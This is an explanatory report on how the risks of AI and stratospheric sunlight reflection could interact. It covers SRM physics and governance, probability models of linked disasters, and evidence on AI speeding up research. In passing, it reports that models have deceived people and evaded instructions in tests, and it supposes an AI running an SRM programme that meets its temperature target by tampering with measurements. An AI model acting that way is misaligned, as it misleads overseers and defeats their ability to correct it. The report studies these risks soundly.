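# How the risks of AI and climate intervention combine when both develop at once

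## What are AI and climate intervention, and where do they stand?

People are developing artificial intelligence (AI) and climate intervention at the same time, and either could affect the whole world. Climate intervention means deliberate large-scale action on the climate system. Its most debated form is solar radiation modification (SRM), which would cool the Earth by reflecting a small share of sunlight back to space. Nobody has used SRM at a scale that changes the climate, but researchers have simulated it many times. In some simulations, a program decides how much reflective material to release.

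*Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) describes one set of such simulations, ARISE-SAI, which appeared in 2022. The researchers gave a climate model a moderate path of greenhouse gas emissions and a target of keeping the Earth's average surface temperature near 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level. Over the simulated years, a control algorithm raised or lowered the amount of sulfur dioxide injected into the upper atmosphere to keep the temperature near the target. In an earlier project, GLENS, the algorithm injected at several latitudes and also held large-scale temperature differences across the globe steady.

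These algorithms are closer to a thermostat than to a modern AI system. The Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025) points out that some of them use precalculated figures for how the model responds to each pattern of injection. Nobody has those figures for the real Earth. The latitudes that worked best also varied considerably between climate models. A real programme would have to make the same decision repeatedly for decades, with worse information. AI would probably have some part in it, but that is only a guess so far.

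### How reflecting sunlight would cool the Earth

About 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, averaged over the globe and over day and night. Clouds, air, particles and the ground reflect about 30% of it. The Earth absorbs the rest, and in a stable climate it sends the same amount of energy back to space as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases trap some of that infrared, so the planet warms until the two flows balance again. Scientists call the initial imbalance radiative forcing. According to the Royal Society, the carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times has caused a forcing of about 2.3 watts per square metre.

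SRM would act on the incoming flow instead. In *Solar Geoengineering*, a review of the field, Parson and Keith (2024) estimate that it would need to scatter around 1% more sunlight. One per cent of the incoming 340 watts per square metre is 3.4 watts, which is more than the carbon dioxide forcing to date and close to what a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause. Methane and other gases add to the forcing and haze from burning fuel reduces it, but the total is still somewhat below 3.4 watts. Reflecting about 1% of sunlight would therefore be enough to offset the warming since 1850, as a global average.

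The most studied way to do this is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft would carry sulfur dioxide about 20 km up into the stratosphere, the layer above the one where weather occurs. Over about a month, the gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, which winds would spread around the hemisphere within a few months. Volcanoes have already shown that the mechanism works. Mount Pinatubo put around 18 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.3°C at the peak, with some cooling lasting a few years.

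The idea is practical because droplets in the stratosphere last one to two years, while rain and settling clear particles released near the ground within days. Parson and Keith estimate that this longer lifetime allows the same cooling with a hundredth of the material. Even so, the Royal Society cites model results in which 1°C of cooling takes 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide every year. Larger doses cool less per tonne because the droplets clump together, reflect less light for their weight and fall out sooner.

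Parson and Keith expect that suitable aircraft could deliver the material for a few thousand dollars per tonne, so one degree of cooling would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. Poulin cites estimates of $2.5 billion a year or less, which presumably assume much less cooling. A large state could pay either amount on its own.

SRM's effects would differ by region because it works differently from greenhouse gases. Greenhouse gases trap heat day and night and in every season, whereas a reflective layer cools most where and when the sun is strong. For the same drop in temperature, SRM would also reduce the world's average rainfall more than a cut in greenhouse gases would. The effects also depend heavily on where the particles are injected. Particles released well into one hemisphere mostly stay there, and cooling one hemisphere alone would shift the belt of heavy rain near the equator.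 Recent simulations use injections at 30° north and 30° south to spread the cooling more evenly.

Parson and Keith report studies of regional harm in which SAI offsets half or less of a moderate amount of warming, evenly in both hemispheres. In those studies, average and extreme temperature and rainfall move further from their pre-industrial state on less than 0.5% of the Earth's surface, and water availability does so on less than 2%. The Royal Society is more cautious about using models to predict effects in a particular region. Many models get the Asian summer monsoon wrong, often making it too weak, and relatively few have simulated SRM at all. The small percentages also depend on the assumption, as much political as physical, that the programme would be gradual and balanced.

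People might not be able to tell from local temperatures whether SRM was working. The Royal Society reproduces four simulations of the temperature in Beijing, with the same emissions and SAI programme but different natural variations in the climate. In the ten years after injections begin, temperatures seem to recover in one run, seem stable in another, and rise in the other two.

SRM would also leave carbon dioxide in the air. Natural processes remove about 40% of a single pulse of the gas in 20 years and a further 20% within a century, but a fifth remains after 1,000 years. The amount in the air therefore keeps growing as long as people emit more than they and nature remove, and the oceans keep becoming more acidic. Because the particles last only a year or two, an operator would have to keep replacing them to mask the warming from a gas that lasts for centuries, and would have to increase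 the dose if emissions continued. Nobody could know at the start how long the programme would need to run, but the Royal Society thinks it could be many decades or even centuries.

This mismatch causes termination shock, the rapid warming that follows if a large SRM programme stops and does not resume. At least half of the warming the programme had offset would return within ten years. Stopping a programme that offset as little as 0.4°C could cause faster warming than in any recent decade. Many ecosystems could not adapt at that speed. A pause of a few months to a year would do little harm if injections then resumed, and a slow phase-out would avoid the shock. The danger therefore depends on how much warming the programme offsets and whether someone can restart it in time.

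Two other activities are often confused with SRM. Carbon dioxide removal takes the gas out of the air, by growing forests or by chemical means, and so treats the cause of the warming, though slowly. Cloud seeding is a form of weather modification that tries to draw more rain or snow from particular clouds, over a small area and a short time. It resembles marine cloud brightening, the second most studied kind of SRM, which sprays sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter, so that they reflect more sunlight rather than produce rain. Poulin's primer calls marine cloud brightening "cloud seeding" at one point.

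### SRM in late 2026

Interest in SRM has grown because emissions have not fallen fast enough. According to *Solar Radiation Management*, a memo from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), the UN Environment Programme expects warming to pass 1.5°C within years and perhaps to peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, Kushnir (2026) noted on 3 December that there was still no decision to use SRM.

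Most of the research is computer modelling. For example, *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026) provides simulation results in finer regional detail so that others can study local effects without an outdoor experiment. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) presents a research plan with stages like those of a drug trial and places the field at stage zero, before any outdoor work. Today's models differ by about a factor of two on how much a given injection would cool the planet. About 40% of that gap comes from uncertainty over how the particles form and grow. Gruener estimates that a well-informed decision on whether to begin would take at least ten years and at least $370 million.

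Outdoor tests have been few and tiny, and opposition has stopped several. Harvard researchers spent a decade planning SCoPEx, which would have released a few kilograms of chalk-like dust from a balloon, and cancelled it in 2024. An Australian programme sprays sea salt over the Great Barrier Reef to shade the coral. In Britain, one team released 400 grams of sulfur dioxide from a balloon in 2022, and a government programme has planned a few small experiments. The American start-up Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" and launches sulfur dioxide balloons. It told the US environmental regulator that its balloons had released about 0.1 tons in total by 2025. One degree of cooling would take roughly a hundred million times that amount every year.

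Funding for SRM is growing faster than before. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) reports $267 million in funding up to the end of 2025. Of this, $214 million came in the last five years, compared with $19 million in 2011–2015. Philanthropies gave 38%, governments 33% and commercial investors 29%. Nearly all the commercial money went to one start-up, Stardust Solutions. Funders have committed another $154 million from 2026 on, and about 94% of the government share is British. SRM funding is still small compared with investment in clean energy, which passed $2 trillion in 2025 alone, while SRM received about $44 million a year between 2021 and 2025.

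The subject has also become more respectable. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate climate intervention. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as a hesitant coming-out for a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

### AI in late 2026

AI, by contrast, is already widely used. The systems at issue here are large general-purpose models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, images and computer code, then train them further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. Older AI systems mostly did one job each, but one of these models can draft a contract, find a bug in a program and work through a proof.

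As of December 2026, these models often work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the model plans the steps, operates a computer and checks its results, sometimes alongside many other agents. The models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading AI companies. More than a billion people use AI. Developers have methods for making models do what people intend and for catching them when they don't, but these methods are still imperfect.

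Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest AI models available to the public. The leading developers also have stronger models that they have not released. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, and these are some months behind. A few firms in two countries therefore lead AI development, whereas universities and non-profits do most SRM research on modest grants.

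A transformative technology is one that could change how societies live, produce or fight as much as electricity or nuclear weapons did. People apply the term to AI because it is useful in almost every kind of work, as electricity was, and because it can speed up research, including research on AI, so that each generation of models helps to build the next. Developers can already see both effects in their own laboratories. Experts disagree widely about how fast these effects will spread through the rest of the economy and how far AI can go in improving itself. SRM could be transformative in a narrower way, by giving whoever ran it some control over the planet's temperature.

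### Legitimacy

Both technologies raise the question of who may make decisions about them. Legitimacy is the accepted right to make decisions that bind others, and political theorists usually trace it to two sources. The first is fair procedure, meaning that the people bound by a decision have a say in it, directly or through representatives, under rules they accept. The second is good results, meaning that the decision serves those people's interests.

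Evidence that an experiment is safe does not make up for a poor procedure, as a 2024 test in Alameda, California, showed. Researchers from the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to study the size and spread of the particles. They made sure the work was legal but told the public only after it had begun. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, reports that independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. The city council stopped the experiment anyway. SCoPEx had an independent advisory committee, which included Talati, but Harvard set it up late in the project. Sami leaders in Sweden opposed even a test flight of the equipment.

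States have hardly any procedure to follow. Parson and Keith find that no international body has a mandate to control SRM. *Who decides?* (2026), from ARIA, the British agency that funds the outdoor experiments, describes three two-day crisis simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other actors. None ended with an agreed framework for governing SAI. Strategic competition and sovereignty shaped the talks more than the climate did, and countries that could not check the evidence for themselves could not take part on equal terms. The role-plays prove little about real diplomacy, but they suggest that better science alone would not settle who decides. AI has a similar gap. Talati notes that it spread without any shared global framework, and the companies that build it have made most of the decisions about what to build.

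### The risks of each technology alone

Almost all claims about the dangers of large-scale SRM come from models or argument, since nobody has tried it. The physical risks are the most studied: shifts in rainfall, damage to the ozone layer, some added air pollution and termination shock. Parson and Keith cite work estimating that heat deaths would fall by about 100 times as much as deaths from dirtier air and ultraviolet light would rise, though again for a moderate and balanced programme.

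The social risks of SRM are harder to estimate. Governments and companies may cut emissions less because they expect another remedy, a risk known as mitigation deterrence. A state or company might also go ahead alone, and a neighbour might then blame it for a drought, rightly or wrongly. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and private firms increasingly pursue these technologies for a strategic edge while governance lags behind. SRM also raises a question of fairness, because rich countries have supplied more than 99% of the research money that SRM360 counts, while many of the countries most exposed to climate change are poor.

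Some of the harm from AI has already happened. Talati lists the spread of extremist content, racially biased surveillance and psychological damage that researchers do not yet fully understand. Criminals and governments use AI for fraud, propaganda and hacking. Many people also expect AI to eliminate jobs faster than new ones appear, and to concentrate wealth and power in the few firms and states that control the best models.

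The most serious of the commonly cited AI risks have not happened yet. AI could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. Governments could hand military decisions to systems that act faster than people can check them, or drop safety precautions for fear that a rival will get ahead. A very capable system could also pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist correction. Researchers have seen models deceive people and evade instructions in tests, so there is some evidence for this last risk. One of the main disputes in the field is whether such behaviour could lead to a lasting loss of human control.

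## When do two risks interact?

A world with both AI and SRM faces the dangers of each, so its total risk is higher than that of a world with only one, even if neither technology affects the other. Two risks interact only when one technology changes the likelihood or severity of harm from the other, or when the two create a harm that neither creates alone. Identifying an interaction requires first knowing what the total risk would be without it.

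### The baseline of independence

Suppose that AI and SRM each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster over some period. Nobody knows the real figures, but 10% keeps the arithmetic easy. If the two risks are independent, learning that one disaster has happened doesn't change the likelihood of the other. The chance of both is then 10% of 10%, or 1%. The chance of neither is 90% of 90%, or 81%, so the chance of at least one is 19%.

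That 19% is nearly twice the risk from either technology alone. The increase comes from unrelated risks accumulating, though it is easy to mistake for an interaction. Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) call this aggregation in *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, as when a wildfire and an earthquake strike the same place.

### Four forms of interaction

A common cause is a third factor that raises or lowers both risks. Hostility between great powers is a plausible one for AI and SRM. Suppose there is an even chance that the powers are hostile. If they are, each technology has an 18% chance of causing a disaster, and if they are not, each has a 2% chance. Each risk averages 10%, but the chance of both disasters is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if the risks were independent, because both are more likely when the powers are hostile. The chance of at least one is slightly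 lower, about 18.4% rather than 19%, because the disasters overlap more often. Simpson and colleagues describe a common cause in the European heatwave of 2018, when heat buckled railway lines while the accompanying drought lowered rivers and restricted shipping, an alternative to rail.

A one-way effect occurs when the development or use of one technology changes the risk from another, even if nothing has gone wrong with the first. For example, growing crops for fuel may cut emissions as intended but make food scarcer. Similarly, operators might trust an AI system's climate forecasts too much and run an SRM programme less carefully. If that raised the chance of an SRM disaster from 10% to 15%, the chance of at least one disaster would rise to 23.5% and the chance of both to 1.5%.

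In a cascade, a failure in one system triggers a failure in another. For example, drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and the burnt slopes later collapse in landslides. Suppose AI and SRM each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but an AI disaster would come first and raise the chance of an SRM disaster to 30%. The chance of both then triples, from 1% to 3%. The chance of at least one stays at 19%, because the cascade makes a difference only when a disaster has already happened. The overall chance of an SRM disaster rises from 10% to 12%, a small increase because there is a 90% chance that no AI disaster happens.

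Finally, some harms can happen only if both technologies exist. For example, an AI system in charge of an SRM programme might learn to meet its temperature target by tampering with the measurements. A specialist in either technology could easily overlook such a harm. If it had an independent 2% chance, the chance of at least one disaster of any kind would rise from 19% to 20.6%. A government could also use AI to forge evidence that a neighbour's SRM programme had caused a drought, but this is a one-way effect, because people forged evidence long before AI and AI only makes the harm more likely.

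### Where to look

People usually want to know the chance of at least one disaster, but that is a poor guide to whether the risks interact. It stays the same in the cascade and falls in the common-cause case. The chance of both disasters changes much more, rising by almost two thirds in the common-cause case and tripling in the cascade.

How much that matters depends on how bad it is to suffer both disasters. Suppose that either one alone causes a loss of 100 units. If the losses add up, the average loss is 20 units with or without the common cause. If the two together cause a loss of 400 units, perhaps because each destroys the means of recovering from the other, the average loss is 22 units when the risks are independent, about 23 under the common cause and 28 in the cascade.

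Severity can therefore link two risks with unrelated causes. Simpson and colleagues give an example from 2020, when floods and tropical cyclones forced communities in the United States, India, Fiji and Bangladesh to evacuate while stay-at-home or distancing rules applied. The pandemic made crowded shelters more dangerous.

Even a long record of joint disasters would not show how the two risks interact. In the common-cause example, someone who hears of an AI disaster should raise their estimate of the SRM risk from 10% to about 16%, because the news suggests that the great powers are hostile. Yet preventing the AI disaster would leave the SRM risk at 10%. The effective remedy is to end the hostility, which would cut each risk to 2% and the chance of at least one disaster to about 4%. In the cascade, preventing the AI disaster would lower the SRM risk from 12% to 10%.

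Nobody has run SRM at scale, so there is no record of how it interacts with AI. A record would also have to be very long to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance by counting events. The evidence has to come from mechanisms: what both technologies depend on, what one supplies to the other, and how quickly a failure could spread before somebody stopped it.

### Interactions that reduce risk

Each kind of link can also reduce risk. If AI improved the monitoring of an SRM programme and cut the chance of an SRM disaster from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 19% to 14.5%. An AI disaster might also frighten governments into removing AI from other critical systems, including SRM. If that lowered the chance of a later SRM disaster to 2%, the chance of both disasters would drop to 0.2%. These examples are conjectures, but no more so than the harmful ones.

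A shared condition can also raise one risk while lowering the other. Simpson and colleagues describe a "water seesaw" in the European harvests of 2018. Drought in the north and centre cut crop yields by up to half in places, while the south had more rain than usual, and its good yields prevented larger swings in food prices. In the earlier example, suppose that one state of the world puts the AI risk at 18% and the SRM risk at 2%, and that an equally likely state reverses these figures. The chance that both disasters happen is then only about 0.4%, although the chance of at least one rises slightly.

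| How the risks are linked | AI disaster | SRM disaster | At least one | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Shared condition moves both the same way | 10% | 10% | 18.4% | 1.6% |
| Shared condition moves them opposite ways | 10% | 10% | 19.6% | 0.4% |
| Use of AI raises the SRM risk | 10% | 15% | 23.5% | 1.5% |
| Use of AI lowers the SRM risk | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |
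| AI disaster makes an SRM disaster likelier | 10% | 12% | 19% | 3% |
| AI disaster makes an SRM disaster less likely | 10% | 9.2% | 19% | 0.2% |

The same connection can both protect and endanger people. Suppose two regions each have an independent 10% chance of a failed harvest, and a good harvest in either could feed both. Without trade, there is a 19% chance that at least one region goes hungry. With trade, people go hungry only if both harvests fail, which has a 1% chance. But Simpson and colleagues point out that trade networks also spread pests and crop diseases, and that one country's policies can push up food prices in another. These effects make the two regions more likely to fail together, which reduces the protection trade provides.

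The risk of termination shock depends on how long SRM stops, since a pause does little harm if someone can resume injections within a year. A second operator would be a good safeguard against a long stoppage, unless whatever stopped the first also stopped the second. If both ran their programmes with the same AI model, one fault might disable both.

Sometimes a single measure lowers several risks. After the drought of 2015–2018, Cape Town's planners found that clearing invasive plants from the land that drains into its reservoirs was the cheapest way to add water. It also reduced the danger of wildfire, protected native species and created jobs. Better relations between great powers might similarly lower the risks of both AI and SRM. The hope of finding such measures is one argument for governing several risks together.

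### Complex, systemic and "poly" risks

Researchers have developed several frameworks for risks that affect one another. Most come from the study of climate, finance and disasters, and they help analysts notice different things.

Climate scientists usually divide a risk into three parts: hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a heatwave, the heat is the hazard, the people in it are exposed, and the old or ill among them are more vulnerable. Simpson and colleagues add a fourth part, the response, because what people do about a danger can create new ones. During the Cape Town drought, richer households invested in their own water supplies, so the city stood to collect less money from them just as it faced expensive decisions about new sources. Planners had not considered that combination in the scenarios they drew up before the drought.

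The extra part suits SRM well because SRM is a response to climate change. An analyst has to count both the harm SRM could do and the warming it prevents, and would miss one of them by listing only the hazards of a warmer climate or only those of SRM. Simpson and colleagues sort assessments into three levels. The simplest assessments cover one driver for each part of a risk, the next cover several drivers that affect one another, and the most complex cover several risks at once, as a study of AI and SRM would. The framework helps to sort interactions, but it doesn't provide a formula for their size.

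Systemic risk is the risk that a local failure spreads through the connections in a system until much of it fails. For example, when one bank defaults, its lenders take losses, and other banks stop lending because they cannot tell which borrowers are safe. The harm from a fault depends on its size, but also on how many organisations rely on the part that failed and how much time there is to contain it. A few companies supply the strongest AI models, so one flaw could appear in many places at once. SRM leaves some time to respond to a failure, because the particles stay in the stratosphere for a year or two after the last flight.

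"Polycrisis" is the broadest and most disputed of these terms. *Characterizing the Global Polycrisis* (Rakowski, Schaan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as several crises that occur together, are causally entangled and do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Critics call the word a fashionable label for a lot of bad news. It dates from 1999, and the World Economic Forum made it popular in its January 2023 risk report.

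The review by Rakowski and colleagues found that descriptions of a polycrisis have much in common, which is fairly reassuring if the charge is that nobody agrees on a definition. They screened 2,299 publications and analysed 59, of which only 22 defined or described a polycrisis. Sixteen of those referred to multiple crises, 14 to their entanglement, and 11 to effects that amplify one another or cascade.

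A more serious version of the charge is that writers state the definition and then don't use it, and here the critics have a better case. Rakowski and colleagues rejected 45 publications that used "polycrisis" only as a buzzword. The publications they kept covered 24 main types of crisis, some of which, such as inequality and war, were treated as both parts and causes of the polycrisis. Most publications described the links between crises only in narrative form. A handful mapped them, and just one used a system dynamics model, which simulates how changes in one quantity feed back on others.

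The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) reports on interviews with 50 experts on polycrisis. They understood the term in four distinct ways, but experts in all four groups rejected the idea that it is merely a buzzword. Their agreement is weak evidence that the term is meaningful, since people who work on a concept seldom think it empty. The explanation for the confusion about its meaning is more useful. Politicians and executives took up the word as a slogan before most scholars did, and it entered research with several conflicting meanings.

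*Polycrisis patterns* (2025) describes recurring feedback structures that analysts can use to map how crises sustain or worsen one another. Researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, treat a polycrisis as a mixture of sudden shocks and creeping changes, and warn that governments tend to prepare for the visible shocks. In the case of AI and SRM, one creeping change could be a gradual loss of staff who can run an SRM programme without AI. Few people would notice this loss until the AI failed.

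More precision would not settle every dispute. *The polycrisis and the uncertainty possibility space* argues that scholars who formalise the concept of polycrisis should be more open about uncertainty and about their political judgements. For example, some people would mark SRM on a map of crises as a threat, and others as a remedy.

"Polycrisis" is too vague to support a conclusion unless the writer names the crises and explains how each affects the others. For a pair of technologies, the term adds little to the plainer idea of interaction, and Rakowski and colleagues excluded studies of fewer than three crises. Here it is mainly useful as a reminder to look beyond the pair for common causes.

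### A model of combined disasters to 2075

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, made one of the very few attempts to quantify interactions that involve AI. They began with five stories about the next half-century: a technological boom that ends in collapse, a climate catastrophe, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms or compounds from laboratories, and a world war. They then chose 19 indicators of technology, society, ecology, health, the economy and government, and extended the past trend of each to 2075.

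To turn each scenario into a projection, the researchers changed the indicators' annual growth rates. A "high" impact changed an indicator's rate by 50%, so that growth of 3% a year might slow to 1.5%, and a "medium" impact changed it by 30%. They modeled slumps on the Great Depression, with about a decade of damage, worst in the first five to seven years. They also combined the scenarios in three ways, one of which joined runaway AI to the climate catastrophe, and added a "monster" scenario in which everything goes wrong.

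The modelled world recovers from a single disaster within 25 years, but when several disasters occur close together around 2050, it does not recover by 2075. Undheim and Ahmad conclude that the world must avoid large cascades "at all costs".

The model's assumptions account for most of this contrast. In the single scenarios, a disaster usually slows growth and a recovery follows. In the combined scenarios, Undheim and Ahmad made growth negative and allowed only "minimal rebound" until 2075, so the model could hardly have produced a recovery. For the monster scenario, they also multiplied the downward impact by 1.1 to 1.3.

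In a simple calculation, assuming that the economy never recovers matters far more than multiplying its rate of decline. An economy that shrinks by 4% a year for seven years and then grows by 2% a year is about 7% larger after 25 years than at the start. If it shrinks by 4% a year for all 25 years, it ends at 36% of its original size. Making the decline 1.3 times as fast lowers that to 26%.

The single scenarios make an equally strong assumption about recovery. In the world war scenario, a nuclear winter in 2070 cuts economic output to 80% below its 2025 level, yet output roughly regains that level by 2075. That would take growth of about 38% a year for five years.

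Undheim and Ahmad also leave unclear how many disasters cause a lasting collapse in their model. In their summary they say three to five, assuming a modest interaction. Later they report that severe effects began only with five to seven when two disasters did just twice the damage of one. In their conclusion they say two or more. The number depends on how strongly they assume that disasters worsen one another, which one would want to learn from such a model.

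Undheim and Ahmad measure the overall effect by economic growth, so runaway AI registers as a boom even as people lose control of their institutions. Output also stays at or above its normal path in the synthetic biology scenario. Yet when the two occur together, the economy eventually declines steeply. In the story, this happens because AI speeds the spread of an organism or compound that has leaked from a laboratory, but the model does not represent that process. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that they did not trace the chain of events from one disaster to the next, and they call for larger models that would.

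*Managing the financial risks of climate change and pandemics* (2021) comes closer to measuring an interaction. It sets out a framework for estimating the economic losses when climate, economic and pandemic shocks coincide, and calculates a "compound risk multiplier" for how much they amplify one another. The multiplier peaks at over 150%. Pandemics and storms have happened often enough to provide some data for such work, but runaway AI and large-scale SRM have never happened.

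Climate intervention plays only a small part in the scenarios to 2075. In one combined scenario, large-scale geoengineering and carbon dioxide removal cool the planet for a time, but emissions from a growing world economy then overwhelm them, and a drought destroys half of all food production. Undheim and Ahmad do not consider what would happen if the geoengineering stopped or if an AI system were running it.

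## Why might powerful technologies arrive together?

In Undheim and Ahmad's scenarios to 2075, the world recovered from a single disaster but not from several close together. The spacing of new technologies also matters, because if two arrive thirty years apart, people have time to learn how to manage the first before the second appears. AI could shorten that gap by speeding up research in many fields at once, and at ten times the present pace the gap would be three years.

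### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technical progress into ten years. They start from the growth of research effort, which for humans is about 4% a year worldwide. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers it would take to do the same work.

The supply of AI labour grows much faster. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in late 2022, first cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold each year, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times the human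 rate.

Growth like this is barely noticeable while AI does a tiny share of the work, but AI soon does most of it. Suppose human researchers do 100 units of work and AI does one. At these rates, the total rises from 101 to 129 after a year and to 733 after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match all human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one.

Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an economic growth model that includes both effects. In this model, making a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow 600-fold, almost doubling every year. Even in their cautious scenario, where developers can no longer make training runs larger, AI research effort grows about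 fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, or roughly ten million-fold in a decade.

Progress would be faster still if AI kept improving itself, with each model finding ways to build a better one. This loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. Otherwise each round gains less than the one before and the loop fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would produce accelerating progress. Their main conclusion, which does not depend on the loop, is that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down.

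The growth model represents research as thinking alone, but researchers also need equipment and have to wait for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million-fold. But a higher requirement doesn't account for steps that no amount of extra effort can speed up. A drug trial that has to follow patients for two years will take at least two years, however many analysts work on it.

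Their better reply is that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could produce a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. AI could also design better experiments, reuse old data and eventually direct robots in the laboratory. This is a good reason to expect many advances within a decade, but it doesn't help much in predicting when any particular technology will arrive, and SRM could easily be one of the slow ones.

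### Asymmetric acceleration

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up but people and institutions do not. If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only faster. They illustrate the problem with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

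They also imagine the past century's technology arriving on its actual dates, but in a world where people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. That is about a tenth of normal waking time, so the mismatch between the pace of technology and the time people have to respond is the same.

Institutions often have fixed schedules as well. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. They consider the delay harmful, and in a pandemic it probably was. But notice periods also give the public a chance to take part, which people in Alameda did not get before the sea-salt test. Rules that slow a decision can help make it legitimate, so dropping them isn't always a good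 way for an institution to catch up with technology.

### What AI has done for research so far

Most of the evidence since 2025 concerns research on AI itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited a doubling time of about seven months. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's plot from before these tasks were added showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

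The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR has also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses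 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that a doubling has already happened without computing power becoming a bottleneck. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks in AI research, though computing power could still become one later.

AI does less well on work that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and says progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

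AI companies' own results are also mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's November figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), show that its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one area.

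*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such figures to criticize forecasts based on METR's trend. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the trend implies lengths 33 times those OpenAI finds in its own work and 41 times those Google finds. Real research is messier than a test, and Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read a time horizon as the amount of ordinary research a model can do alone. But it does not explain away the doubled pace at Anthropic, which METR estimated mainly from the models' progress.

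MacAskill and Moorhouse were therefore right that AI labour would grow fast, and it has begun to speed up at least one field, AI research. But AI research is unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers. A doubled pace in that field is weak evidence of how much AI will speed up research that depends on aircraft and weather.

### Which steps towards SAI could AI shorten?

Gruener's estimate that an informed decision on SAI would take at least ten years comes from Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, which divides the technical work into 45 activities. The current phase of modelling and laboratory work should take two to three years. A phase of small outdoor experiments would take four to eight years, and one with a larger, sustained release would take four to eleven. In total, the work would take 10 to 22 years and cost between $370 million and almost $1.4 billion.

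Reflective estimates how long each activity would take, but how far AI could shorten it is a guess from the kind of work involved.

| Step | Reflective's estimate | How far AI could shorten it |
|---|---:|---|
| Simulations in finer regional detail | 1–2 years | A lot: mostly computing and analysis |
| Fast approximations of climate models | 1–2 years | A lot: mostly computing and analysis |
| Feasibility study for a new aircraft | 6–9 months | A lot: mostly design |
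| Instruments to track a plume of particles | 1.5–2 years | Partly: design is faster, building and testing less so |
| Aircraft modification for the first experiment | 1–2 years | Partly: engineers still have to fit and test the equipment |
| Chamber studies of how particles form | 2–3 years | Partly: fewer and better experiments |
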